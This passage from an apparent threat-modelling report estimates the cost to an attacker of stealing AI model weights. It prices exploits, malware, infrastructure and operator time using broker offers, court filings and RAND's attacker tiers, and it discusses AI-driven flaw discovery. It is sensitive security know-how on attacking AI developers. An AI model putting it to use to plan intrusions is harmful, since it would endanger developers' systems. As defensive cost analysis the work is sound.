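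An estimate that assumes blind attempts can be too high if the intruder can scout first and learn which step will work. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) gives an example in which disabling either of two components is enough, but an attack costing 10 works on a component only if that component has also suffered a fault, which happens half the time. Attacking both blindly costs 20 and succeeds 75 percent of the time. An attacker who first sees which component has the fault gets the same 75 percent for at most 10, with an expected cost of 7.5. The paper distinguishes expected cost from maximum cost, and the maximum is the useful figure for a single attack on a fixed budget.

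Very cheap attempts make even a tiny chance of success worthwhile. *Failure got cheap*, by the blogger lucavauda, describes an AI search for software flaws that made about 1,000 attempts for less than $20,000 and found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. If each attempt cost $20 and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, spending $20,000 would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker can search for flaws on its own computers, where nobody notices the failures, but a thousand attempts on a developer's live network would attract attention long before the money ran out.

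### When layers and attempts affect each other

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the steps or attempts are independent. Buldas and colleagues admit that this may not hold in their own attack trees, and there are particular reasons to doubt it when the target is a hardened developer.

Defensive layers can share a weakness, which makes an attack cheaper than an estimate that prices each layer separately. *k-Zero Day Safety*, by Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, describes a small network in which two machines run the same remote login software. A single zero-day in that software opens both machines. If the owner blocks outside connections to the login software on the first machine, every path requires two different zero-days. The paper therefore counts distinct flaws and does not assume that they are independent. An estimator can likewise count the price of each distinct exploit once,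 however many machines it opens.

A shared weakness can also remove most of the benefit of extra layers. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each layer. If the layers are independent, the attacker gets through two of them 1 percent of the time and through four 0.01 percent of the time. Now suppose each layer still fails 10 percent of the time overall, but there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw that opens every layer, such as a weakness in a login system they all use. The attacker then gets through two layers about 5.3 percent of the time and through four about 5 percent of the time. This is why RAND counts only independent layers, but a security team can be wrong about which of its layers are independent.

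A failed attempt can change the next one's chance of success. It may alert the defender, who then fixes the flaw or watches more closely, which makes the attack more expensive than the estimate. But the attacker may also learn which accounts matter and which alarms go off, which makes the attack cheaper. The table compares these cases for the same $2 million attempt and $10 million budget, using made-up figures for how fast the chance of success changes.

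| Between attempts | Chance of success on each attempt, if the earlier ones failed | Chance within $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20% every time | 67% |
| The defender reacts | 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 34% |
| The attacker learns | 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% | 84% |
| The attack needs a flaw that has an even chance of existing | 40% every time if the flaw exists, otherwise 0% | 46% |

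If the defender reacts as in the second row, more money hardly helps. Even an unlimited budget would raise the chance of success to only about 35 percent.

In the last row, the first attempt has the same 20 percent chance as in the others, but if the flaw doesn't exist, every later attempt fails too. Buldas and colleagues' network attack has this problem. Its 0.27 percent chance of success already accounts for there being only a 0.6 percent chance that the company's system has an exploitable bug. Repeating the attack can't raise the chance of success above 0.6 percent, so the $4.1 million per success in the earlier table is too low for an attacker with only this one target. It would be right for an attacker who could try the same method on hundreds of similar companies, but very few companies hold the weights of a leading AI model.

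Misjudging the dependence between attempts can distort an estimate as much as getting the price wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If attempts are independent, a $10 million budget gives a 36 percent chance of success at $4 million per attempt and an 89 percent chance at $1 million. The chance of success differs by about as much between a case where the defender reacts to earlier attempts and one where the attacker learns from them.

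## Pricing exploits

Exploits have more published prices than any other part of an intrusion, but most of those are advertised offers. Brokers, which buy exploits from researchers and resell them to governments and other customers, announce the most they will pay for an exploit against a given product but rarely disclose what they paid. An estimator who mixes advertised and paid prices can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

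A court record or leaked contract is the best evidence of an exploit's price, because it shows what a buyer agreed to pay. A government's statement about its own purchases is nearly as good. Journalism with named sources comes next, then journalism with anonymous ones. A broker's advertised offer is weaker than any of these, since the broker may never have paid it. An asking price on a criminal forum is weaker still, because the seller may have nothing to sell.

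*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks about 150 prices in roughly this way. AI research agents compiled it, and it contains some errors, such as giving October 2025 as the date of a prison sentence imposed in February 2026. It works best as an index because it names the original source of each price, which an estimator should check before relying on a figure.

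Even the confirmed prices are a skewed sample. A sale usually becomes public because someone hacked the buyer, arrested the seller or leaked a document, so the sample leaves out the most careful dealers. Intelligence agencies' purchases almost never become public, but a leaked US budget for 2013 shows that the National Security Agency set aside $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. At $40,000 to $250,000 each, that would have bought between 100 and 600 exploits, but the budget gives no individual prices.

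### What buyers have paid

The first five sales in this table come from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, and the last three come from court filings about thefts from the US defence contractor L3Harris.

| Year | Exploit | Agreed price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2007 | Linux, to a US government agency | $50,000 | The seller's published account |
| 2013 | Adobe Flash, non-exclusive | $45,000 | Leaked company emails |
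| 2014 | Windows, exclusive | $95,000 | Leaked company emails |
| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader, exclusive | $80,500 | Leaked company emails |
| 2016 | Locked iPhone 5C, to the FBI | $900,000 | *Washington Post* reporting |
| 2022 | Unidentified L3Harris tool | About $240,000 | Court filing |
| 2023 | Unidentified L3Harris tool | $2 million | Court filing |
| 2025 | Unidentified L3Harris tool | $500,000 | Court filing |

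The emails belonged to Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company that was hacked in 2015. They show some bargaining, with the seller of the Windows exploit first asking for $150,000 and the seller of the Adobe Reader exploit asking for $100,000.

The FBI's supplier in 2016 was a small firm called Azimuth Security. L3Harris bought it in 2018 and merged it with another firm to form Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies. The best recent price evidence comes from Trenchant, because one of its executives, Peter Williams, stole its products and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker.

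Williams took at least eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025. In *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia valued the contracts at up to $4 million and said he received $1.3 million. The State Department repeated the $1.3 million figure when it sanctioned the broker, in a statement that Scoop republished as *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*.

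The news site Zero Day, in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), took the terms of individual contracts from the court's Statement of Offense. The first contract was for about $240,000, one in December 2023 promised $2 million for one tool, and one in June 2025 promised $500,000. These total $2.74 million, so if there were exactly eight tools, the other five sold for roughly $250,000 each.

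Much of the $4 million depended on the tools continuing to work, so the gap between it and the $1.3 million doesn't mean that the broker negotiated a lower price. The June 2025 contract, for example, provided for $300,000 at once and two later payments of $100,000, the last due in September, after Williams had confessed to the FBI in August. Zero Day also notes that the filing describes $1.3 million as the minimum he received in upfront payments, so his total may have been higher.

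The average price per tool is therefore between about $160,000 (what Williams received) and $500,000 (what the contracts promised). The promised figure is closer to what a buyer who keeps paying would spend on a working exploit. Neither is a clean market price, because Williams had no development costs to recover and was selling under a false name. The tools were also components, and some may have been useful only in combination with others. The buyer did not get exclusive use either, since Trenchant was selling the same tools to its own customers.

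Trenchant's loss was far greater than the price. The Department of Justice put it at $35 million in its release on the sentence. According to Zero Day, that number began as Williams's own estimate for just two of the tools. The court eventually ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. A company that sells one tool to several governments loses all of that income when the tool leaks. An estimator should not use such a loss as the price of an exploit, because no single attacker would have to pay it.

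### What brokers advertise

| Broker | Date of offer | Top advertised price | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | November 2015 | $500,000 (briefly $1 million) | iPhone |
| Zerodium | September 2016 | $1.5 million | iPhone |
| Zerodium | January 2019 | $2 million | iPhone or Android |
| Zerodium | September 2019 | $2.5 million | Android |
| Crowdfense | 2019 | $3 million | iPhone or Android |
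| Operation Zero | September 2023 | $20 million | iPhone or Android |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | $9 million | Phone takeover by text message |
| Advance Security Solutions | August 2025 | $20 million | Any smartphone |

These are all maximum prices for full exploit chains that take over a phone, usually without its owner tapping anything. Chains that need a tap or work only on older phones sell for less.

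In February 2026 the US government sanctioned two of the four brokers, Operation Zero and Advance Security Solutions, along with Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, as The Record reported in *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*. Sanctions make it harder for the companies to move money and deal with Western researchers, but they don't force Operation Zero, in St Petersburg, or Advance Security Solutions, in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, to close, and neither is known to have stopped buying. Zerodium's last price in the table is from 2019, which is too old to show that it still buys exploits. Crowdfense is the only one of the four with a fairly recent price list and no sanctions against it.

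RAND's range of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day is based on Zerodium's old price list. The top figure is Zerodium's September 2019 offer for an Android exploit. RAND describes the figures as sale prices, but they are offers, and in the year RAND published them, Crowdfense was advertising more than three times the top figure. Tierney and colleagues' Marine Corps model depends on the same list.

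This also affects the exposure cost. The $2.5 million used as an example of R, the cost of replacing a tool, is the price of a phone exploit. If the attacker would instead lose a server exploit that costs $250,000 to replace, a 10 percent chance of exposure has an expected cost of only $25,000.

### Why the two kinds of price differ

Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price and is worth the payoff someone expects from it. The same exploit can therefore have very different prices on the same day. For example, one US agency offered $10,000 for the Linux exploit in the table of sales. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

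Exclusivity also raises the price. In 2024, a forum seller asked about $30,000 for an exploit against a corporate VPN gateway, the device through which remote staff connect, and about $60,000 to sell it to only one buyer. A careful attacker has a reason to pay double, because other users make the exploit more likely to be caught, though an attacker who needs to get into only one company may not care who else has it.

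When a buyer pays in stages, the expected cost is lower than the headline price because the tool may fail before later payments are due. Suppose the $500,000 tool from June 2025 had a 20 percent chance of failing before each of the two later payments. The buyer would expect to pay $300,000, then $80,000, then $64,000, for a total of $444,000. Maintenance adds to the headline price. In one contract, Williams agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A year at that rate would add $120,000, half the price of the first tool he sold.

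Brokers also have a reason to advertise high prices for publicity. A $20 million offer gets press coverage around the world, and the broker owes nothing unless someone delivers exactly what it described. *Confirmed Historical Prices* compares Operation Zero's $20 million offer with the average of about $162,000 that Williams received per tool, and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one. That comparison is misleading, because the offer was for a complete phone chain and nobody has shown that Williams sold one. The court filing links only one of his contracts to an advertised offer, and the agreed price of $2 million "was consistent with" what Operation Zero had advertised. *Confirmed Historical Prices* also uses a rule of thumb that brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. One contract can't refute that rule, but it is a good reason not to apply a fixed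 discount to every offer.

Subscriptions complicate the average price further. Around 2012, several small firms sold packages of about 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or about $100,000 each. A customer that used only five effectively paid $500,000 for each. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that some government customers have bought a firm's whole catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted. Rising prices have probably made this less common.

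### Who gets the money

A broker's advertised offer is what the broker will pay a researcher for an exploit. The attacker buys from the broker or a later reseller and pays more. The offer can therefore be lower than what an attacker pays, even if it is higher than what most researchers receive.

DeSombre Bernsen's study for the Atlantic Council has the best recent evidence on these markups. She consulted about 30 people, most of whom asked not to be named. They included heads of exploit companies, US acquisition officials and former intelligence officers. A former official at the White House cyber office told her that a researcher who doesn't know the going rate may sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the final customer might then pay $750,000 to $1 million.

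Brokers' declared commissions are much smaller, at around 15 to 17 percent according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. If every middleman kept 15 percent of the resale price, an exploit would have to pass through 13 of them to rise from $100,000 to more than $750,000. A markup that large must come mostly from dealers who buy the exploit outright from someone who doesn't know its value. The markup is also one official's illustration, not an average, so an estimator shouldn't multiply every researcher's price by seven or ten.

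The payments to Williams have the same limitation. US officials say Operation Zero passed some of his tools on to others, but nobody has published the resale price. The broker agreed to pay $2 million under the contract, and its customers presumably paid more.

The right price therefore depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency with its own contacts among researchers may pay close to the broker's offer. A crime group that depends on resellers also pays their markup, if they will sell to it at all. DeSombre Bernsen found that even in the legal market, sellers without government connections struggle to find government buyers. Trust matters so much because a customer can't safely inspect an exploit before paying for it, so a criminal group with $1 million to spend could still fail to find a seller.

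### Phones are expensive, but the weights are on servers

Most of the best-known prices are for phone exploits, because nearly every person a government wants to watch carries a phone. These exploits can also matter to an AI developer, for example if an employee approves logins on a phone. But the weights sit behind other software: web servers, remote login tools, identity systems that decide who can sign in, hypervisors (which keep the virtual machines on a shared server apart), and the specialised programs that train and run models. Public prices for exploits in this software are old or missing.

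| Target | Public price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | $500,000 in 2019, up to $3 million in 2024 | Offers from Zerodium and Crowdfense |
| Outlook email | $400,000 | Zerodium offer, 2019 |
| Apache or Microsoft web server | $250,000 | Zerodium offer, 2019 |
| OpenSSH remote login | $250,000 | Zerodium offer, 2019 |
| VMware hypervisor | $200,000 | Prize at a Chinese hacking contest, 2019 |
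| Corporate VPN gateway | $30,000 to $60,000 | Forum asking price, 2024 |
| Identity systems | None in *Confirmed Historical Prices* | – |
| Machine-learning software | None in *Confirmed Historical Prices* | – |

The server prices need updating, but it is unclear by how much. Crowdfense's top offer for Chrome doubled between 2019 and 2024, from $1.5 million to $3 million. Its 2024 offer was also six times Zerodium's 2019 offer, although the two companies may not have wanted quite the same kind of exploit. If server exploit prices rose by similar proportions, the $250,000 offers would now be between $500,000 and $1.5 million. RAND's $1 million ceiling for OC3 falls within that range.

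RAND's example of a $500,000 Chrome exploit has the same problem. A crime group with the maximum OC3 budget could buy one with half its budget at that 2019 price, but would need three times its budget at Crowdfense's 2024 maximum price.

An exploit can be available even if no price for it is published. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a Google count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, 48 percent of them in enterprise technology. That is about 43 exploits for a type of product with almost no published exploit prices, and some of the attackers probably made their own.

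An attacker who can't buy an exploit has to pay for the research. DeSombre Bernsen was told that a zero-day exploit against a widely used product may take between six and eighteen months of full-time work. If a skilled researcher costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, a successful project costs $150,000 to $450,000. If half of such projects fail after the same amount of work, the average cost per exploit doubles to between $300,000 and $900,000.

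An OC3 operation can afford those sums, but RAND allows it several months, compared with a year for an OC4 operation. A criminal group that starts from nothing may therefore run out of time. Adding researchers raises the cost and doesn't always speed up the work, because each one first has to learn how the product functions. Software that the developer wrote for its own use is even harder to research, because an outsider may have no copy to study.

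Attackers also usually get in without zero-days. DeSombre Bernsen stresses that phishing and flaws with published fixes are often enough. Pesoli and colleagues cite breach data from the US company Verizon, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability of any kind in 20 percent of cases, with stolen or misused credentials in 22 percent and by phishing in 16 percent. A hardened developer should have closed many of these routes, but an estimator should still look for a path that needs no zero-day before pricing one that does.

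### AI has made flaws cheaper to find

In 2026, AI models began to find serious flaws in large numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla later credited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in a single Firefox release, 180 of them high severity. The AI search that lucavauda described, which found a 27-year-old bug, cost less than $20,000.

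That $20,000 and the $3 million price of a browser exploit are for different products, so the gap between them doesn't show that prices have collapsed. Pesoli and colleagues, two of whom work for the security firm Bynario and one for the compliance company Vanta, distinguish between a suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw, an exploitable flaw, and a chain that works in a real operation. They use "bugonomics" to mean the study of what each costs to produce and how its value changes with that cost.

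Their model describes the work of defenders, but an attacker goes through the same early stages:

**cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of searching + cost of checking) ÷ number of confirmed flaws**

To calculate the cost per flaw shown to be exploitable, the model adds the cost of testing flaws for exploitability to the cost of finding them. It then divides the total by the smaller number of flaws that pass the test.

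Suppose an AI search costs $20,000 and finds 100 possible flaws. An expert paid $150 an hour spends four hours checking each one, for $60,000 in all, and confirms 30. The expert then spends 40 hours on each confirmed flaw to find out whether an attacker could use it, for another $180,000, and concludes that three are usable. In this invented example, the expert's work raises the total cost from $20,000 to $260,000.

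| Product | Total spending | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaw | $20,000 | 100 | $200 |
| Confirmed flaw | $80,000 | 30 | $2,667 |
| Flaw shown to be exploitable | $260,000 | 3 | $86,667 |

If the AI search became free, the cost of an exploitable flaw would fall only from $86,667 to $80,000. If AI also did nine tenths of the expert's work at negligible cost, the cost would fall to $8,000. Exploit prices therefore depend mostly on how much of the checking and exploit writing AI can take over. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview included demonstrations in which the model developed exploits on its own, which is some evidence that AI can already do a good deal of this work.

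### A dependable exploit costs more

An exploit that works once on a test machine may still be useless in an operation. The attacker needs to know whether it works on the version the target runs, how often it fails, and whether a failure leaves traces. Government buyers often require tests of all this before they pay, and the software vendor may fix the flaw during testing.

DeSombre Bernsen reports that modern systems tend to require several exploits in sequence. Small differences in reliability compound across such a chain. A chain of three exploits succeeds in 51 percent of attempts if each exploit works 80 percent of the time, and in 86 percent if each works 95 percent of the time. An attacker has good reason to pay for the more reliable chain if the developer monitors its systems closely, because a failed attempt could expose all three exploits.

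Not every exploit works in every chain. A firm missing one part of a chain may have to buy it from a middleman, often without learning who else has it. Cheaper discovery makes the missing part easier to find, but someone still has to make the parts work together and keep them working through each software update.

### Whether prices will fall

AI could lower exploit prices by making skilled labour less scarce. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find and exploit zero-days, but that only a few hundred could learn to do it well. Buyers pay partly for access to those few hundred. If an AI model can do much of their work, more sellers can enter the market and more attackers can develop their own exploits.

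Defenders have the same models, though, and attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 alone. Automated bug-finding improved greatly over the past two decades, but defences improved faster. Developing an exploit took days or weeks in the early 2000s and now takes six to eighteen months, and advertised prices have risen too. Pesoli and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the price of a production exploit chain will fall to the cost of running a model.

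But fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Pesoli and colleagues expect the shortage to shift to the people who must check reports, write patches and release them, especially in open-source projects with few maintainers. Until a patch is released and installed, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it. AI developers rely heavily on open-source software, so their security depends partly on how quickly volunteers can clear the backlog.

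The exploits that remain may not last. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, Claudia d'Antoine (2026) calls an exploit a "half-day" if it is still unknown to the vendor but attacks software that AI models are searching intensively. For a short time it works as well as any other zero-day, but its owner has to assume that a competitor or the vendor will soon find the same flaw. D'Antoine, who runs Margin Research, a firm in this industry, expects supply to swing between glut and shortage, and thinks a lone researcher can no longer plan on one big sale. She offers no prices or measured lifetimes, so the idea is plausible but not yet backed by data.

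Whether half-days would make an intrusion cheaper depends on how long the attacker needs them. If exploits last L months on average, with a constant risk of failure, an attacker who needs one working throughout an operation of T months has to buy:

**expected number of exploits = 1 + T ÷ L**

Suppose a traditional exploit costs $1 million and lasts a year, while a half-day costs $200,000 and lasts a month. An attacker running a six-month operation expects to need 1.5 traditional exploits, costing $1.5 million, or seven half-days, costing $1.4 million. Each half-day costs 80 percent less than a traditional exploit, but the operation costs almost the same. If the attacker needs an exploit only once, to get in, using a half-day cuts the cost from $1 million to $200,000. Cheap, short-lived exploits therefore help most with the first step of an attack, and a developer that forces an intruder to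 keep breaking in removes much of the saving.

The effect should also vary with the software. AI companies and vendors give the most attention to browsers and operating systems, so exploits for these are the most likely to become half-days. Obscure appliances and internal tools get much less attention, so an attacker with a capable model may be the first to search them, and the resulting exploit could be cheap and long-lasting. A developer can reduce this risk by searching its own systems first, but only where it has the code and someone to fix what it finds.

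Public exploit prices do not yet show which effect is stronger, because the newest broker offer in the table (August 2025) and the newest confirmed contract (June 2025) both predate Mythos Preview. An estimator can run the calculation twice, once with the older price and once with a much lower one. An OC3 group cannot afford a browser exploit at $3 million. At $600,000, it could buy one and have $400,000 left for the rest of the operation.

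## Pricing infrastructure and operator time

A crime group that has bought a browser exploit still needs servers to work from, software to run on the machines it reaches, and people to do the work. In *Same Same, but Different* (2024), Bernsen, who later wrote the Atlantic Council study, lists what an offensive operation needs: a way in, which the exploit provides, malware to install, a means of communicating with the malware, and someone trained to run the operation. The servers are cheap. People's time can cost more than the exploits, but the published totals leave most of it out.

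### Two published price lists

Recorded Future's undated *Dissecting the Costs of Cybercriminal Operations* lists what criminals pay to steal from bank customers with a network of infected computers. Renting a server from a host that tolerates crime costs $150 to $200 a month. A licence for banking malware costs $3,000 to $5,000, and the add-on for each bank costs $150 to $1,000 more. Hiding the malware from antivirus software costs $20 to $50 each time, and spammers charge $400 per million delivered emails.

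Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, doesn't total these prices. A month of attacks on one bank's customers, with the malware disguised again each day and a million emails sent, would cost between $4,300 and $8,100. That is below RAND's $10,000 ceiling for OC2, but it leaves out exploits, pay, and what is probably the largest expense, the 50 to 60 percent commission that a reputable money launderer takes from each payment. Someone who steals model weights to use them wouldn't pay that commission, because they have nothing to launder.

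Positive Technologies' 2019 study *Hack at all cost* priced the tools of more advanced groups. The company, a Russian security firm that the US government later sanctioned, looked at 29 groups and advertisements on 190 dark-web sites. It estimated the cost of the toolkit used by Silence, a group that robs banks, at $55,000 or more. When Silence stole $930,000 from Russia's PIR Bank in 2018, it used tools worth at least $66,000, and the people who withdrew the cash would have taken between $140,000 and $465,000.

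Positive Technologies' estimate for espionage groups starts at $500,000, but the basis for it is weak. It is based on APT38, which also robs banks, although it uses the same tools as an espionage group. APT38 has 26 malware families of its own, which Positive Technologies priced using the cheapest advertisement for custom development it could find. It says elsewhere that criminals will pay $20,000 or more for one custom tool, so it probably reached its estimate by multiplying $20,000 by 26, which gives $520,000.

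| Operation | Total | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of banking malware, at Recorded Future's prices | $4,300–8,100 | Server, malware, email delivery | Pay, exploits, laundering |
| Silence, by Positive Technologies | From $55,000 | Toolkit | Operators' pay, cash withdrawal |
| APT38, by Positive Technologies | Over $500,000 | Development of 26 malware families | Operators' pay, zero-days, servers |

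Positive Technologies itself warns that real costs may be much higher. But $500,000 overstates the cost of one more attack, because the group keeps its malware and can reuse it. Spread over ten attacks, that sum would come to $50,000 each.

Leaving out the operators' pay matters more. APT38 stays in a victim's network for 155 days on average. Paying ten people $25,000 a month each to work on the attack for that long would cost about $1.3 million, more than twice the price of the malware.

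### Servers and other infrastructure

Positive Technologies puts servers, domain names, web hosting and private network connections at about $1,000 for an attack. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, cites a figure of more than $95,000 for the infrastructure that the Russian group Fancy Bear used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Mature groups pay more because they want infrastructure that is hard to notice and keeps working when defenders shut part of it down. Some run separate operations to take over legitimate servers, so they spend staff time instead of rent.

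The higher figure is the safer estimate for an attack on a hardened developer, but it is still less than 1 percent of RAND's budget ceiling for an OC4 operation and just under 10 percent of the ceiling for OC3. An error in this figure will rarely change which tier can afford an attack, except for OC2, whose budget is about a tenth of what Fancy Bear spent.

Smeets distinguishes two kinds of infrastructure. An attacker uses control infrastructure to run an operation and generally discards it if the operation fails. The attacker keeps preparatory infrastructure, such as databases of possible targets. An estimator should therefore count the cost of control infrastructure again after each failed attempt. Five attempts at $95,000 each would cost $475,000. Preparatory infrastructure belongs in the full cost of a newcomer's programme, but adds little to the marginal cost for an established agency.

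### What money can't readily buy

Some commercial tools are expensive for attackers only because the seller screens its customers. Cobalt Strike, a program for testing a network's defences, officially cost $3,500 a year when Positive Technologies did its study. Because its developers checked buyers strictly, black-market copies cost $30,000 to $40,000, around ten times the official price. That is an obstacle for an amateur, but not for a group with $1 million.

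Screening matters less when attackers can use free tools. Positive Technologies found that 48 percent of the groups it studied used a free Microsoft administration toolkit. Prices for tools that exploit a known flaw also fall quickly. One such tool sold for $10,000 in 2017, and an equivalent was available to criminals for $400 two years later.

Custom malware is harder to price because much of it never reaches an open market. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) describes ShadowPad, a program for controlling infected computers. More than thirteen Chinese state-sponsored groups have used it since at least 2015. Suppliers appear to provide such tools to these groups under private commercial arrangements. A group with such an arrangement may get a tool for a fraction of its development cost, but outsiders can't get it even if they have more money.

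Published figures for custom malware differ by a factor of up to 380. Positive Technologies gives a starting price of $20,000 for a tool and lists FinSpy, a commercial spyware package, at $1.6 million. Tierney and colleagues' Marine Corps model implies about $2.5 million for a simple implant and $7.6 million for a complex one. These products differ greatly in quality, and the Marine Corps figures are rough assumptions. A hardened developer's monitoring would probably catch the cheapest malware, so an estimate that uses $20,000 needs a reason to expect that such a tool would go undetected.

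An attacker may also want a copy of the target's systems to practise on. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter inside a network, and how to handle it, than to find a flaw. Armed forces therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks for training and testing. Smeets calls them essential and very costly but gives no price.

If a test copy has no known price, an estimator can work out what it would be worth to the attacker. Suppose each attempt costs $2 million and testing raises the chance of success from 20 to 40 percent. The expected cost of a success falls from $10 million to $5 million, so the attacker should be willing to spend up to $5 million on the copy. An attacker can rent servers similar to an AI developer's and install the same commercial software, but will still lack the programs the developer wrote for itself. A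 copy that differs more from the real network improves the odds less.

RAND lists interception of communications among the state resources available to OC4 and OC5. One of Smeets's examples shows why it has no market price. The British agency GCHQ, possibly with help from allied agencies, broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages during 2010 and 2011. It could then intercept the communications of people using smartphones abroad. An agency that already has this access might add a target at little cost, whereas a crime group would have to break into a telephone company first. For most criminal attackers, the estimator should remove interception from the attack tree rather than invent a price for it.

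### Pricing people's time

The price of labour is easy to calculate once the estimator has decided whom to count:

**labour cost = people × months × loaded monthly salary**

A loaded salary is pay plus overheads such as equipment, offices, training and management. The $300,000 a year used above for an exploit researcher comes to $25,000 a month.

Deciding whom to count is harder. Smeets lists the developers, operators, testers and system administrators that a cyber force needs, then adds people who register accounts and buy tools, specialists who choose targets, analysts who know the target organisation, strategists, lawyers and administrative staff. A criminal group can do without the lawyers, but it still has to study the target, prepare its tools and interpret what it finds.

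The table prices a hypothetical operation by a small, skilled team at $25,000 per person-month. It assumes the team buys its exploits, so it includes no time for finding software flaws.

| Work | People | Months | Person-months | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and management | 2 | 12 | 24 | $600,000 |
| Studying the target | 3 | 4 | 12 | $300,000 |
| Building and testing malware | 5 | 8 | 40 | $1,000,000 |
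| Running the intrusion | 4 | 6 | 24 | $600,000 |
| Analysing what comes back | 4 | 6 | 24 | $600,000 |
| Support | 2 | 12 | 24 | $600,000 |
| **Total** | | | **148** | **$3,700,000** |

Counting only the people running the intrusion would give $600,000, less than a sixth of the total. Counting the same labour twice would produce an overestimate. If the group buys its malware for $1 million, that price already covers the developers' time, so the estimator should add only the cost of testing and adapting the malware.

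How much analysis an operation requires depends on what the attacker wants. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* concludes from leaked files that the main problem for i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, was processing stolen data rather than breaking in. Many of its products helped clients search and sort stolen emails and documents. Nobody has to translate or read stolen model weights, but a thief may still need analysts to work out where the developer keeps them and engineers to get the model running.

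RAND's objection about tools a state already owns applies less strongly to labour. An agency can use one exploit against several targets in the same week, but an operator who spends six months on an AI developer can't spend those months on another target. The agency loses the other work the operator could have done, even though it would have paid the salary anyway. An estimator should therefore include close to the full cost of operators' time, unless the agency's staff would otherwise be idle.

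### A hundred person-years in China and the United States

The best public evidence on attackers' pay comes from i-Soon, whose internal documents were leaked online in February 2024. The Inquirer's *Chinese hacking industry* (2024), a republished Associated Press story, cites a 2022 salary document showing that most staff on i-Soon's security assessment and software development teams earned 5,600 to 9,000 yuan a month. The story converts 9,000 yuan to $1,267. At that rate, 5,600 yuan is about $790, not the $915 it prints, so annual pay was roughly $9,500 to $15,200.

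That is pay without overheads. Dividing the company's revenue by its number of staff gives a rough idea of the loaded cost. i-Soon's chief executive claimed revenue of 70 million yuan, or $9.7 million, for 2021. The number of staff is less certain. HarfangLab gives roughly 70, while Bernsen reports that the founders spoke of around 100 and that the leaked rosters contain about 130 names. Revenue per head was therefore between about $75,000 and $139,000.

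Revenue is an imperfect substitute for cost. Some of it came from selling software, and the chief executive may have exaggerated. But the Inquirer story reports that i-Soon lost money, in which case its costs were higher than its revenue.

| How a year of work is priced | One person | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| i-Soon pay, without overheads | $9,500–15,200 | $950,000–1.5 million |
| i-Soon revenue per head | $75,000–139,000 | $7.5–13.9 million |
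| US contractor, at an assumed $300,000 | $300,000 | $30 million |

The US price of operator time is 20 to 32 times i-Soon's pay, but only two to four times its revenue per employee. Much of the apparent gap arises because the US price includes benefits and overhead, while i-Soon's pay does not. The US price is also an assumption, and at $200,000 a year per operator, the same work would cost $20 million.

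A hundred people at i-Soon couldn't do the work of a hundred experienced American contractors. Most of the staff had vocational training instead of a university degree, and clients complained about the quality of the data. According to Bernsen, one of the company's engineers said in 2022 that four or five people in his department could carry out an intrusion. If one employee in ten could do that work, getting a year of a capable intruder's time would mean paying ten people for a year. At i-Soon's salaries, that would cost between $95,000 and $152,000, though the other nine would presumably do some useful work too.

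BushidoToken's *Lessons from the iSOON Leaks* (2024) cites an i-Soon presentation that lists three intrusion teams, a security research team and a support team, about 70 people in total. HarfangLab describes the company's methods as crude, mainly phishing, and thinks it had trouble finding malware. Yet i-Soon broke into government bodies and telephone companies in many countries over about ten years. Cheap labour was good enough for those targets, but this is weak evidence that it would be enough against a developer that has closed off the usual routes.

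Low pay may also make an operation easier to expose, and an attacker could lose some of what it saves on wages if a resentful employee leaks its tools. BushidoToken thinks a vengeful former employee is a leading suspect for the i-Soon leak, and staff had complained about their salaries. HarfangLab's analyst prefers the theory that a foreign hacking group broke in, but acknowledges that this is opinion. The leaked files let researchers connect i-Soon to earlier attacks.

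These wage differences make dollar totals hard to compare across countries. RAND's tiers list people and time separately from money, so an estimator can avoid part of the problem by also comparing person-months, which don't depend on wages. The invented operation above needs 148 person-months. A ten-person OC3 group has about 60 if "several months" means six.

### Smeets's case for people over exploits

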